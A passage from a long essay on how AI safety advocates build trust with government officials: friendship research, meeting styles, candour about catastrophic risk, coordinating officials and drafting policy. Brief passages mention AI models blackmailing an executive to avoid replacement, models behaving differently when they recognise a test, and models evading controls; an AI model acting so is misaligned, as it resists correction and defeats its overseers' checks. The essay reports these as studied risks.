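| 50, casual friend | 3 years 4 months | 1 year 6 months | 9 months |
| 90, friend | 6 years | 2 years 9 months | 1 year 5 months |
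| 200, close friend | 13 years 4 months | 6 years 2 months | 3 years 1 month |

The government abolished DSIT less than three and a half years after it opened. An outsider who had lunch with one of its officials every month from the start would have become a casual friend at about the end of that period.

The thresholds are averages, and some people become friends much faster. They also don't show that the hours cause the friendship, because people who like each other choose to spend more time together. Hall's participants had just moved and many were probably looking for friends, whereas an official may already have enough friends. Fifteen hours over a year may also build less of a friendship than fifteen hours over nine weeks, since each person forgets some of what the other said last time. It is therefore optimistic to expect a friendship from a monthly lunch.

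An official can trust an outsider without being a friend. If the outsider makes a small promise at each lunch, such as to find a figure or keep a remark confidential, then by the twelfth lunch the official has seen whether the outsider kept the first eleven. This record, which comes mostly from what the outsider does between lunches, is reasonable evidence about their reliability.

### Questions, small talk and shared food

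In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), Aron and colleagues tried to make strangers feel close more quickly. They paired students who didn't know each other and gave them 45 minutes of increasingly personal questions to answer in turn. Other pairs spent the time on small talk. Afterwards, the first group rated their closeness at about 4 on a seven-point scale, and the small-talk group at a little over 3.

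That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but Aron and colleagues doubted that the method produces loyalty or commitment, which are closer to what an official needs from someone who has seen a draft. The method also depends on both people answering. The early questions, such as whom you would most like to have as a dinner guest, would be fine at a working lunch. But a later one is about your most terrible memory, and an official who had come to discuss model testing might well want to leave at that point.

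Some small talk may still be better than none. In *Schmooze or Lose* (Morris et al., 2002), students negotiated by email, and some pairs first got to know each other in a short phone call. Those pairs built more rapport and negotiated more successfully. This is some support for talking about other subjects before AI risk, but the comparison was with strangers who had only exchanged emails, and two people at a restaurant table will probably chat a little anyway.

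The most direct evidence on food comes from two papers by Woolley and Fishbach. *A Recipe for Friendship* (2017) found that people trusted a stranger with more money in an investment game when the two had eaten similar food. In *Shared Plates, Shared Minds* (2019), pairs of strangers ate crisps and salsa before acting out a wage dispute between a company and a union. Pairs who ate from shared bowls reached a deal after about 9 days of imaginary strike, while those who ate from separate bowls took about 13.

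These experiments suggest that how people eat can matter, not only whether they leave the office. They don't show that a meal is better than no meal, since everyone ate something. If the findings hold for officials, an outsider might suggest a place that serves dishes to share, at no extra cost. This is unlikely to do much more than make the lunch slightly friendlier.

### From strangers in a laboratory to officials

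None of these friendship and food experiments included officials, and there is good reason to expect smaller effects on them. The students had no reason to suspect their partners, who hadn't chosen them and weren't asking for anything. An official knows that the researcher picked them because of their job. The researcher's friendly questions could create some warmth, but they could also seem like a tactic, particularly if the official has heard the same questions from a lobbyist.

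The experimenters also measured something different from what matters in government. Aron and colleagues measured how close people felt immediately after the conversation. In the wage dispute, both sides lost money each day without a deal, so they had a strong reason to agree. An official usually loses nothing by thanking the researcher and leaving the draft unchanged. Even an official who feels close to a researcher has to persuade a director and a lawyer who weren't at the lunch.

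Being friendly probably helps somewhat with officials too. Haynes and colleagues' interviewees liked working with researchers who were easy-going and available at short notice, and a pleasant first lunch probably makes a second more likely. Shared food or personal questions are much less likely to make a trained civil servant accept a claim about AI that they would otherwise have rejected, and it would be worrying if they did.

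Recommendations and a record of kept promises are a safer basis for trust than a researcher's personal interest in the official, though the evidence for them comes mainly from interviews and workplace surveys. They are also easier to check, because the official can ask a colleague whether the researcher's last briefing was accurate but can't easily tell whether the researcher is genuinely interested in the official's children.

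An outsider at this stage has little room for error. A third of the policymakers in the Australian interviews described relationships with researchers that had deteriorated, and some complained that researchers had repeated confidential conversations. Hamm and colleagues cite research suggesting that people draw stronger conclusions from bad behaviour than from good. If McAllister is right that attachment leads people to excuse each other's lapses, an official might forgive a close friend for one leak, but probably not someone they had met for only 15 hours. The official's colleagues would also soon hear about it.

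## Being useful, and deciding when to speak plainly about catastrophic risk

An outsider who believes that AI could kill everyone has to decide how much of a half-hour meeting with a civil servant to spend on that risk. The civil servant may have a consultation closing on Friday and little interest in anything else. Helping with the consultation makes a second meeting more likely. But if the outsider only ever helps, the civil servant could go a year without learning what the outsider fears.

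### Three ways to conduct a meeting

Segerie describes three ways to conduct a meeting. In the first, which he calls the bazooka, the outsider delivers a prepared briefing and spends little time on what the official needs. This makes sense to someone who thinks they will get only one chance. Segerie says many technically trained newcomers do it because they expect dangerous AI soon.

A useful assistant asks what the official is working on this month and helps with it, even if the work has little to do with catastrophic risk. The help might be a short note on a question that puzzles the official, or an introduction to someone worth knowing.

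Weeks or months after the first favours, the official has a question that does touch on the outsider's main concern, and calls the outsider for advice. Segerie thinks the outsider can get their real message across at this point, because the two now trust each other.

He thinks the bazooka is riskier with a few advisers who all know each other than with a large parliament. If a prepared pitch wins over one official in five and alienates another one in five, an outsider who tries it on 200 legislators can expect 40 supporters and can tolerate 40 who refuse to meet again. With four advisers, the same pitch has a 41% chance of winning over nobody and a 59% chance of alienating at least one, who may then warn the other three.

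Segerie says he learned from experience that acting as a useful assistant works better in these small circles. That is some evidence, but he was also becoming more experienced and better known as he changed his approach, so he can't be sure how much the approach itself helped. A useful outsider may also never get the call about catastrophic risk, because an official who has received three good notes on procurement may think of them only as someone who knows about procurement.

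### From the first meeting to the first favour

Preparing for a first meeting takes an hour or two. The outsider should read what the official's team has published recently, look for any open consultation, and aim to arrive with one good question about the official's work.

García Martínez learned from a colleague to accept an offer of coffee before a meeting. A member of parliament had offered to fetch them both one, although the meeting was short and already running late, and the queue was long. García Martínez declined, but the colleague accepted, and explained afterwards that visitors who have time only for their talking points look like salespeople who will disappear once they have what they want.

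The outsider can then ask what the official is working on and which part is hardest, listening for a question they could answer within a week. For example, if the official says that nobody in the team knows which tests an AI supplier could reasonably run, the outsider could write about that.

The note should be private, about a page long, and limited to that question. Segerie says CeSIA often tells officials in its memos that they can safely say something or support a measure because another official document already uses the same framing. CeSIA also commissioned a poll in which French respondents supported AI red lines by nine to one, and uses it to reassure political advisers. Sometimes one can also add one's own ideas. When CeSIA worked on the G7 Hiroshima Process's questions for AI companies, it added one about protecting whistleblowers and another about the point at which a severe risk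 becomes unreasonable.

A note is more useful if its author admits what they don't know. Lawmakers meet so many confident people that confidence doesn't impress them much. García Martínez recommends knowing one's own subject thoroughly, saying when a question falls outside it, and saying how certain one is of each claim. A researcher could explain how a model behaved in a test and add that they don't know whether procurement law lets a department demand the results.

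It also helps to avoid the field's vocabulary. Segerie attended a French Senate seminar on "alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and found that the speakers meant quite different things by the word. He now prefers to describe a particular experiment in which a model misbehaved.

After the note, the outsider might introduce the official to an engineer in another department who has faced the same problem. Later they can send a relevant document and say that no reply is necessary. Some of these contacts should come without a request, because an official who hears from someone only when that person wants something will soon dread the emails.

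This seems to conflict with another piece of García Martínez's advice, to leave people with something to do. A parliamentarian once interrupted a briefing to point out that they could go home very aware of the problem and still not know what to do about it. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps much earlier. But a next step can help the official's own work rather than be a favour to the outsider. For example, a civil servant who is worried about untested AI systems could ask the government's own AI safety institute for a briefing.

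### Who makes use of the help

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers a theory of why lobbyists do favours like these. It argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators pursue aims they already share, rather than trying to change their minds. Legislators care about more issues than they and their staff have time for. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text or news of how colleagues will vote effectively gives them more time, and a legislator who shares the lobbyist's aim will spend some of it on that aim. This would explain why lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them, a pattern researchers had long noticed.

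When a note saves a legislator time, how much of it they spend on AI safety depends on their existing priorities. In the simplest version of the theory, they divide the saved time in the same proportions as before. If a note saves four hours, a legislator who already spends half their time on AI safety would put two of those hours into it, while one who spends 5% would put in 12 minutes.

Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will seldom help legislators who are uncommitted on an issue, because the help would probably go to waste. Nearly all officials who have never taken part in AI safety are uncommitted on it, so this prediction counts against building relationships with them by being useful.

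One solution is to offer help that the official can use only by doing some work too. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, which requires recipients to put in some of their own money. An outsider might offer to draft three questions about testing if the official can find room for them in a consultation. Accepting would take time away from the official's other work.

The theory also fits civil servants less well than legislators. A legislator can largely choose what to work on, but a civil servant whose minister wants guidance on testing will write it whether or not it interests them. An outsider's help may then improve the guidance without changing how long anyone spends on it. The simple version of the theory also leaves out favours that outsiders do mainly to get a hearing later. Still, Hall and Deardorff give AI safety groups some encouragement, since they expect legislators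 to welcome like-minded groups that can offer expertise but no votes or campaign money.

Even so, spending a year doing favours on unrelated subjects would be a mistake, because an outsider needs to find out fairly early whether an official might come to share their aim, and can't do that without telling the official what it is.

### What one conversation can change

Segerie's argument that a single meeting achieves almost nothing rests on research into deep canvassing, in which campaigners knock on doors and have longer, more personal conversations than usual. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three such experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 American voters.

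The first experiment was about immigrants without legal status. Canvassers gave one group of voters arguments for more welcoming policies and corrected common misconceptions. With a second group, they also exchanged stories. They asked each voter about a time when someone had shown them compassion, told a story about an immigrant they knew, and listened without judging. A comparison group had a short chat about something else.

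The table gives the effects in standard deviations. It includes an earlier study by the same two researchers and their later experiments on attitudes to transgender people.

| Conversation | Effect on everyone who identified themselves at the door or on the phone | Estimated effect on those who went on to talk |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, stories and a video, 2016 study | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigrants, arguments and stories | 0.08 | 0.12 |
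| Immigrants, arguments only | 0.02, easily chance | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, stories and a video | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, stories in a video only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, stories by phone | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Segerie's figure of 0.08 is therefore right, but it includes people who came to the door and then declined to talk. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Among those who did talk about immigration, the effect would move a typical person to about the 55th. The effects were small but lasted, and the effect on immigration policy was still detectable three to six months later.

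An official might change more or less than these voters did. Americans have firm views on immigration, and the canvassers called during an election campaign in which it was a major issue. An official who has never thought about losing control of AI is less likely to have a firm view to give up. But a minister's chief of staff has so much else to deal with that they may forget the conversation by the afternoon. Also, Kalla and Broockman used follow-up surveys to measure attitudes, and an official whose attitude has shifted slightly may still leave a draft unchanged.

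The comparison between arguments and stories is more useful for planning a meeting. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, which is a reason to doubt the bazooka. The conversations with stories were also longer, about 11 minutes compared with 5, but Kalla and Broockman didn't find in their second experiment that longer conversations worked better. Their later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), tries to separate the kinds of story, and its results favour hearing about somebody else's experience. For an official, the closest equivalent may be an account of what happened to another department when an AI system went wrong, though nobody seems to have tested this.

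The canvassers also raised their subject at the start, by asking what the voter thought of the policy. They then listened, and explained their own view near the end. So the experiments support listening before arguing, but not waiting until the third meeting to raise the topic.

### The dispute over candour

Many people who work with governments would still wait to raise catastrophic risk. Their reasons appear in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 online conversation between the users habryka and OliviaJ. OliviaJ had moved to Washington and become more sympathetic to people who keep their fears to themselves. OliviaJ had heard second-hand of someone whose congressional office took them less seriously after they raised existential risk, and other staffers had predicted the same reaction. It also takes a long time to explain how "AI might take over" leads to a particular clause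 in a bill. OliviaJ was therefore tempted to mention the larger fear briefly and talk about terrorists and foreign adversaries.

Others report that concrete threats persuade people better than extinction or loss of control. A commenter on Segerie's July 2026 post had convinced a political operator that a terrorist cell with a capable AI could make a deadly virus. The commenter couldn't name anyone who had convinced one that a superintelligent AI might escape control. Another commenter described a trial by the research group Social Change Lab with about 3,500 people. Of the eleven harms it tested, extinction resonated least, and reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. The result suggests that people need to be able to picture how a catastrophe would happen, though the participants were not officials.

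ControlAI uses the word "extinction" in the first sentence of its UK campaign statement. When it showed the statement to some members of parliament and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing that word. García Martínez found this discouraging and sometimes believed them. More than 100 parliamentarians have since supported the statement. García Martínez advises asking how many people a piece of feedback comes from, and requiring much more evidence before giving up a central message than before changing a detail.

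The prediction was clearly wrong, but that doesn't show that using the word "extinction" helped. ControlAI had no milder statement for comparison, and one might have attracted 50 supporters or 200. The statement also attributes the warning to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies, which makes it easier to accept. Of more than 150 meetings, 140 were first briefings. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a politician can hear the word at a first meeting and still offer support, but it provides little evidence about how candour affects a relationship with a civil servant over a year.

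Segerie, who prefers to be useful first, has since criticised his own side for saying too little. He writes that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss existential risk freely with him are vague about it in public. CeSIA was vague too, and someone persuaded it to remove the risks page from its website. Segerie now considers the removal a mistake, even though it made the site look a little more institutional.

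He also describes a joint letter from about ten organisations to an international consultation. Most of them had publicly called for red lines on AI, but the letter referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, not even cyberattacks. The organisations feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the rest of the letter. Segerie calls leaving the risks unnamed a defensible bet. CeSIA pushed the organisations to name them, hesitated for two weeks, and then sent its own submission.

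Segerie only partly agrees with ControlAI. He still thinks it can be sensible to hold back at a first meeting, for example if the official could adopt a worthwhile measure without believing in catastrophic risk. But he points out that if officials adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it, nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

A reader of the post raised a more immediate problem. A staffer who hears in a meeting that AI could cause human extinction, then finds nothing about it on CeSIA's website, might reasonably conclude that a serious organisation would have mentioned something so important, and that the people who do talk about extinction are cranks. Segerie replied that restoring the page wasn't a priority, because 99% of CeSIA's impact comes from other work. Another reader asked how he could know that the website wasn't doing harm. That seems a fair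 question, since an official who lost interest after reading it would be unlikely to tell CeSIA.

Vagueness can mislead people even when every sentence is true. In the 2023 conversation, OliviaJ calls one version of this the "missing mood". If an outsider thinks everyone might die but tells an official only that governments should balance innovation and safety, the official may judge from the mild tone that the problem needs little attention. OliviaJ also acknowledges that a grave tone can get a person laughed out of the room.

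Much of the disagreement is easier to resolve if one separates naming the risk from arguing for it. Naming it takes ten seconds: "My organisation works on the possibility that people lose control of very advanced AI, and I think that could kill a lot of people. Today I'd like to hear about your guidance." The argument can wait until the official asks or a relevant decision is close. A reader's reply to the 2023 conversation *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re: how to talk in DC* recommends a similar approach of explaining the stakes in terms the official can follow, connecting them to the official's own concerns, and then listening, without treating persuasion as one's job. That reader acknowledges having very little experience of such meetings.

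On balance, I-can't-say-it-yet is a weak default: the case for it consists mostly of predictions and second-hand stories, and the best-documented prediction was wrong.

Speaking plainly about catastrophic risk early on can still end a relationship, which is a serious loss where only three or four advisers matter. But if an official would never agree to discuss the subject, it is better to learn that early than after a year of meetings.

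### Friendliness with a purpose

An official knows that a visitor from an AI safety group has come for a reason, so having a purpose isn't in itself deceptive. Deception begins when the visitor deliberately withholds something that would change how the official behaves. For example, a civil servant might complain about a director to someone they consider a friend, but would be more careful if they knew the friend would record the complaint for colleagues.

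The speakers in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* try to work out where privacy becomes deception. Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, sympathises with people who find their fears too complicated to explain, but much less with people who ask others to hide their connections. A few people working on AI governance had asked OliviaJ to play down their friendship if anyone enquired, so an honest answer would have looked like a betrayal. OliviaJ's rule is to answer truthfully when asked about associations and never to ask others to play them down.

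A direct question is the clearest test of whether someone will speak plainly. Habryka objects to an expert who answered "I don't know" when a senator asked how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might come. That answer could be honest, since nobody knows, but it would be evasive if the expert had an estimate and shared it freely with friends. An outsider who privately puts the risk at 10% should tell an official who asks, and add that other experts put it far lower or higher.

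Habryka's practical worry is that people who discover a group's hidden ties stop believing anything it says, and are extremely hard to win back. OliviaJ was glad that Politico had exposed some of the ties in Washington, and thought at the time that the exposure had barely obstructed anyone's work.

The outsider can check a plan for the relationship by imagining the official reading it. A plan to introduce her to an engineer who has run these tests would embarrass nobody. The outsider shouldn't ask about her divorce to build rapport, because it would be embarrassing if she read that in the plan.

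Help can also turn into flattery without anyone intending it. Segerie warns that an outsider who never says what they really believe risks becoming a sycophant. His own kind of memo usefully tells an adviser that a good measure is politically safe, but an outsider who enjoys the adviser's gratitude may begin to look for safe measures and stop asking whether they are good. Some measures are both good and politically safe. In Transformer, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives the example of better preparation for AI-enabled cyberattacks. This would serve even a government that has no interest in AI safety, so an outsider can honestly recommend it to one.

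An outsider may be flattering an official if they praise a draft to the official but criticise it to colleagues, or if they have told the official nothing unwelcome for three months. It helps to include one real criticism in every note, for example that a proposed test would miss a model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

Even honest, useful help can distort a government's priorities. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes Matt Yglesias's summary of how the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig uses a theory from Hall and Deardorff to explain political corruption. In this account, legislators care about several issues and come to rely on lobbyists for help. Wealthy interests supply most of that help, so legislators spend more time on the parts of their agenda that those interests share, even without bribes. A well-funded AI safety group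 could have the same effect on a small policy team. The group can reduce this problem by asking what the official would otherwise be working on, and by offering less help when that work is important.

### When the official leaves

A relationship with one official ends when that official changes jobs, unless the outsider has prepared for it, ideally while the official is still in post. An outsider who has met two of the official's colleagues, including a civil servant likely to stay after an election, doesn't have to start again from nothing.

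When an official announces a move, the outsider can ask for a short meeting with the successor, ideally with the departing official there too. If there is no time for that, a two-line email introduction from the official is much better than a cold email. The outsider should then tell the successor who pays them and what they want, because the successor has not agreed to any of it. A new political adviser may want to keep some distance from their predecessor's contacts, and it is wise to let them.

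An official's successor is more likely to inherit their documents than their opinions. A clause that requires a test may look like pointless bureaucracy to someone who never heard why it is there. This is another reason to be candid early, since an official who understands the clause's purpose can explain it in the handover note. The outsider can help by writing a page that anyone in the department could understand, explaining the measure, the risk it addresses and the best objection to it.

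An official who has left their department is worth meeting occasionally, because they may move to one that matters more or return after the next election. But they still have a duty to keep their old department's confidences, so the outsider shouldn't ask them for inside news.

An election can replace a whole group of advisers at once and change the government's priorities. Whittlestone contrasts the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with the Paris AI Action Summit of early 2025, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone advises preparing proposals that have no chance today, so they are ready if interest returns. Outsiders can also get to know opposition politicians before the election, as long as they tell each party the same thing. García Martínez warns that people notice when a message changes with the audience.

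Government interest can return suddenly. When Anthropic's Mythos model drew governments' attention to AI-enabled hacking in 2026, CeSIA tried to use the moment to raise other risks. Segerie admits that CeSIA made mistakes and was too slow, and concludes that the analysis and relationships have to exist before a crisis begins. So outsiders have a reason to stay in touch with officials who currently have nothing to decide.

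### One civil servant over twelve months

Suppose a civil servant in London is drafting guidance on how public bodies should test AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, before letting them handle people's records. The draft goes to the director in late September. A researcher at an AI safety non-profit gets a first meeting in January.

| Month | Contact | What the researcher does |
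|---|---|---|
| January | 30 minutes in the office | Explains who funds the non-profit and names the risk in one sentence. Asks about the guidance, and learns that nobody in the team knows which tests a supplier could run in a week. |
| February | Email | Sends a page on three such tests, and marks the paragraph on procurement law as outside their expertise. |
| March | 45-minute coffee | Asks what was wrong with the note. Offers an introduction to an engineer elsewhere in government who has run similar tests. |
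| April | None | Leaves the civil servant alone. |
| May | 75-minute lunch, each paying their own share | Spends about 20 minutes explaining how people could lose control of advanced AI, then asks which step is least convincing. |
| June | Email | Answers that objection in a page and attaches a good article by someone who disagrees. |
| July | 30-minute call | Answers a question about a supplier's claims and asks for nothing. |
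| August | None | Leaves the civil servant alone during the holidays. |
| September | 45 minutes in the office | Makes a first request, which is for the guidance to ask whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Offers to draft the question if the civil servant will put it to the director. |
| October | Email | Shortens the question after the director's comments. |
| November | 30 minutes in the office | Meets the successor, because the civil servant is moving to another department. |
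| December | 75-minute lunch, each paying their own share | Asks what was useful, what wasn't, and whether to stay in touch. |

The two of them talk for five and a half hours, far less than the 50 or so that people typically need to become casual friends. The researcher's work between meetings might take another 30 hours. Almost all of it concerns the guidance, and the main conversation about catastrophic risk takes 20 minutes.

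The September deadline sets the date of that conversation. Having it in May gives the civil servant four months to think, check the claims with colleagues and raise objections before the researcher asks for anything. If the draft were due in March, the conversation should happen in February, even though the two would hardly know each other.

The researcher may be going too fast if the civil servant takes longer to answer each email or redirects questions to the department's general mailbox. Two unanswered notes in a row are a good reason to skip a month. The civil servant may just be busy, so the researcher could also reasonably ask whether the notes are still useful.

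The signs of going too slowly are easier to miss because the meetings are pleasant. By June the researcher should be able to state the civil servant's main objection to the argument about losing control of AI. If the researcher can't, they have probably never made the argument properly. Another sign is that the civil servant introduces the researcher to a colleague as a testing expert and seems unaware that the researcher works on anything else.

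The civil servant may also hear the whole argument in May and not be persuaded. The researcher should still finish the work they promised on the guidance, and can then invite somebody else to the autumn lunches.

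## From private agreement to a shared strategy

Suppose a researcher's lunches with officials go unusually well, and after two years twenty officials in one government privately agree that companies should have to test AI models before releasing them. The government may still do nothing, because each official heard the argument alone and only the researcher knows that all twenty agree. The drafter leaves out a testing requirement because the lawyers would probably object, and the lawyers never look for a legal power to require it because it isn't in any draft.

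### Twenty officials who wait for each other

Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when most people in a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others don't. Prentice and Miller (1993), in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus. On an 11-point scale, students rated their own comfort at about 5 and the average student's at about 7. They saw other people drinking cheerfully and assumed those people were as comfortable as they looked.

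In *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, Mildenberger and Tingley (2019) surveyed the public and elites in the United States and China. Every group underestimated how many other people held pro-climate views, and support for climate policy rose when people learned the true figures.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, that also measured what people did. Young married men met in sessions of about 30. Nearly nine in ten privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure for their session. Of those men, 32% then signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

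A Saudi husband could sign up without anyone else's help, but an official often can't achieve anything alone, so the number of colleagues they expect to join in matters. Suppose that four of the twenty officials would speak up for testing if they expected three others to. Another six would need to see four others speak up, and the last ten would need to see nine.

At first nobody speaks up because nobody else is doing so. If the researcher brings the first four officials together over lunch, each can count on three others, and all four speak up. The next six see four colleagues speaking up and join them. That makes ten, which is enough for the remaining ten to join, so all twenty are now speaking up. If the lunch had instead been with four of the last ten, none of them would have spoken up, because each would still have been six colleagues short.

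The result is also fragile. If the middle six needed to see five supportive colleagues instead of four, support would stop at four people. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used examples like this to show that two groups with almost the same preferences can behave very differently. No outsider knows the real numbers, but it makes sense to start with the officials who need to see the fewest colleagues agree first, even if they are fairly junior.

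How the first four find out about each other also matters. The researcher could email each of them to say that the other three agree, but an official who gets that email doesn't know whether the others got one too. If she thinks a colleague still feels alone, she will expect him to stay silent, and will stay silent herself. Over lunch, all four hear each other say they agree, so their agreement becomes common knowledge. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas et al., 2014) reports experiments in which people were more willing to risk working together when both heard about the opportunity over a loudspeaker than when each received a private message.

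There is little evidence that many officials are hiding a concern about AI. Segerie thinks most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, which would mean most have no opinion to hide. Pluralistic ignorance becomes an obstacle only after private conversations have begun to persuade officials. Officials who stay silent may also be right that their colleagues disagree.

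The public evidence available to officials does suggest that hardly anyone is worried. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and found that only one contained the word "takeover". A reader of *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* then used an AI model to search for the idea instead of the word, and found 108 submissions (7%) that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that only about ten of them discussed it in terms of extinction or human disempowerment. He reads the low number as a sign of self-censorship, though many of the organisations that made submissions may care more about other problems.

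Some officials can't act even when they all know they agree. Segerie says the US position was the final obstacle in several international forums, and one-on-one meetings in Paris would not have changed it.

### The four levels

Segerie's ladder for policymakers has four levels, numbered 0 to 3. The last column of the table combines his advice with inferences from the threshold example.

| Level | What the official thinks or does | What may lead to the next level |
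|---|---|---|
| 0, aware | Knows that serious people see a big problem | Hearing the case several times, from people who don't work together |
| 1, convinced | Believes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe | A specific measure within the official's power |
| 2, engaged | Actively pushes for safety | Colleagues who also push, and political cover |
| 3, champion | Keeps pushing when it is costly or nobody else will | |

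To convince policymakers who are aware of the risks but not yet convinced, Segerie shows every audience an experiment on "agentic misalignment", in which AI models running a fictional company's email sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. He also relies on repetition, because he often ignores a problem until he hears about it from a second, independent source, and he assumes that officials do the same. He cites McCombs and Shaw's research on agenda-setting as support, but it compared what the news media emphasised with what voters thought important, a setting quite different from private meetings with officials.

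The sources have to be independent. If three organisations share a funder and a set of talking points, an official who finds out will probably count them as one source. An engineer in the official's department who has seen a model misbehave may be more convincing than all three.

Champions are very rare. Segerie counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed very advanced AI or loss of control, but puts only about three members at the champion level. One is Senator Josh Hawley, who introduced a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit advanced systems for evaluation, even though his own party's administration favored the opposite approach.

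A reader proposed a finer scale with eight levels, and Segerie agreed with it. It separates officials who are privately concerned from those who have said so on the record. Pluralistic ignorance keeps officials from moving from the first group to the second. A civil servant can't go on the record the way a senator can. For her, it may mean saying in a meeting with two other departments that she thinks the risk is real.

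A shared strategy doesn't require everyone to reach level 1. The finance official has to accept that testing is worth its cost, and might do so out of concern about cyberattacks. But somebody involved has to understand the larger risk, or the group may choose tests that would never detect it.

### Introducing officials to each other

The researcher first asks each official separately whether they would like to meet others with similar concerns. Telling one official that another agrees would be a breach of confidence, unless the other has given permission. Officials who hesitate can give a conditional answer, such as "yes, if at least three others say yes". The researcher then reveals the names only if enough people accept, so nobody who said yes is exposed if too few others do.

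Segerie has suggested anonymous joint statements for a similar purpose, so that civil servants, policymakers and AI company employees could express what they already think privately. A statement from forty unnamed officials would show others who agree that they aren't alone. But they still wouldn't know whom to call, and readers would have to trust whoever checked the signatures.

The first meeting should be small and bring together officials whose powers complement each other. A drafter, a lawyer and the person who would run the tests can get further than three drafters. The researcher can leave after the introductions, since the officials will probably discuss their departments more freely without an outsider present.

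Officials who meet this way can easily start to look like a faction. Civil servants talk to colleagues in other departments all the time, and nobody minds if the meeting is in their diaries and their managers know its subject. But a meeting they would have to hide from their managers shouldn't happen, and the researcher shouldn't encourage them to work around a minister who has decided against testing.

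### How information spreads between colleagues

Officials also pass on what they learn without an outsider's help. In Zelizer's experiments with state legislators, those whose officemates had attended a briefing on a bill became more likely to cosponsor it. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, estimates that this indirect effect was 80% as large as the direct one, so eight officemates followed for every ten legislators persuaded by a briefing. In an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann, Zelizer gave a figure of about 60%.

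Both figures are rough. Zelizer's (2018) *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* gives separate results for the second of the two experiments. After adjustment for differences between bills and legislators, a briefing by the caucus staffer raised cosponsorship by 4.4 percentage points among those who received it (standard error 3.7) and by 6.4 points among their officemates (standard error 3.0). Hearing about a briefing is unlikely to persuade people more than receiving one, so the larger effect among officemates is probably due to chance.

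Legislators received the briefings between weeks five and eight of a session of about fourteen weeks, and started to respond around week eight or nine. Their officemates followed around week ten or twelve. Zelizer thinks the officemates were copying what they saw their colleagues do. Civil servants don't publish lists of what they support, so their colleagues have nothing to copy until somebody states a position, aloud or in writing.

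These officemates had mostly chosen each other and tended to be friends from similar or neighbouring districts. Zelizer cites an earlier study that used the random assignment of offices in Congress and found no significant influence between office neighbours. So a researcher who wants an idea to spread should ask an official which people's judgement they rely on, and pay less attention to who sits nearby.

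Assistants may matter more than either. Zelizer gave the first round of briefings himself, as the caucus's unpaid intern, from a tiny desk in a room shared by two legislators' assistants. He told Grossmann that everything in the office happened in that room. In a ministry, the equivalent might be the minister's private office, where junior staff handle every paper.

Another finding supports approaching two close colleagues separately. Zelizer's published article, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), found that signals from colleagues added to the effect of other information rather than replacing it. The drafter may therefore be more likely to act if the lawyer she trusts has also had a briefing.

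Zelizer warned Grossmann that information would probably spread less on contested or prominent issues, because legislators already know more about them. The bills in the experiments helped veterans, which hardly anyone opposes. Testing AI models is more contentious, although most officials still know little about it.

### Drafting something together

Once a few officials have met, they need to write something together. People can agree for months that "AI safety matters" before they start drafting and find that one of them means fraud and another means human extinction. One page is enough if it covers the risk, the measure, who will do what and by when, and what the group still disagrees about.

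Drafting also gives officials a chance to correct the outsider. Suppose the researcher proposes that AI companies report serious incidents to the government within 24 hours. The lawyer explains that the department can demand reports only from companies that sell to it. The drafter adds that the standard contract comes up for revision in March and then not for another two years. The official who would receive the reports has two staff, who could read about ten a week.

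The researcher can also correct the officials, who want to leave out incidents that happen during a company's own tests because nobody was harmed. The researcher explains that a model that evades its controls in a test may be the best warning the government ever gets. The researcher and the officials settle on a contract clause, ready by February, that covers only incidents in which a model evaded its controls, including in tests.

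Unlike the original proposal, this strategy is shared. The researcher gave up a general reporting duty in exchange for a measure the department can enforce, and the officials now know why the clause includes tests. If the officials had only signed the researcher's draft, they would have discovered after the announcement that they lacked the necessary legal power.

### Getting the wording into an official document

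Every reader of an official document can see that an institution has accepted its wording, and CeSIA often uses such wording in its memos to reassure officials. Segerie gives two examples that he says CeSIA got into official documents.

One is the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a questionnaire that AI organisations answer voluntarily. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes it. Segerie says this is where CeSIA added its questions on whistleblower protection and on when severe risks become unreasonable.

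The documents support half of this. The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asks how organisations classify risks, "such as unreasonable risks", but not where they draw the line. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* adds that question, in almost the same words as Segerie's description.

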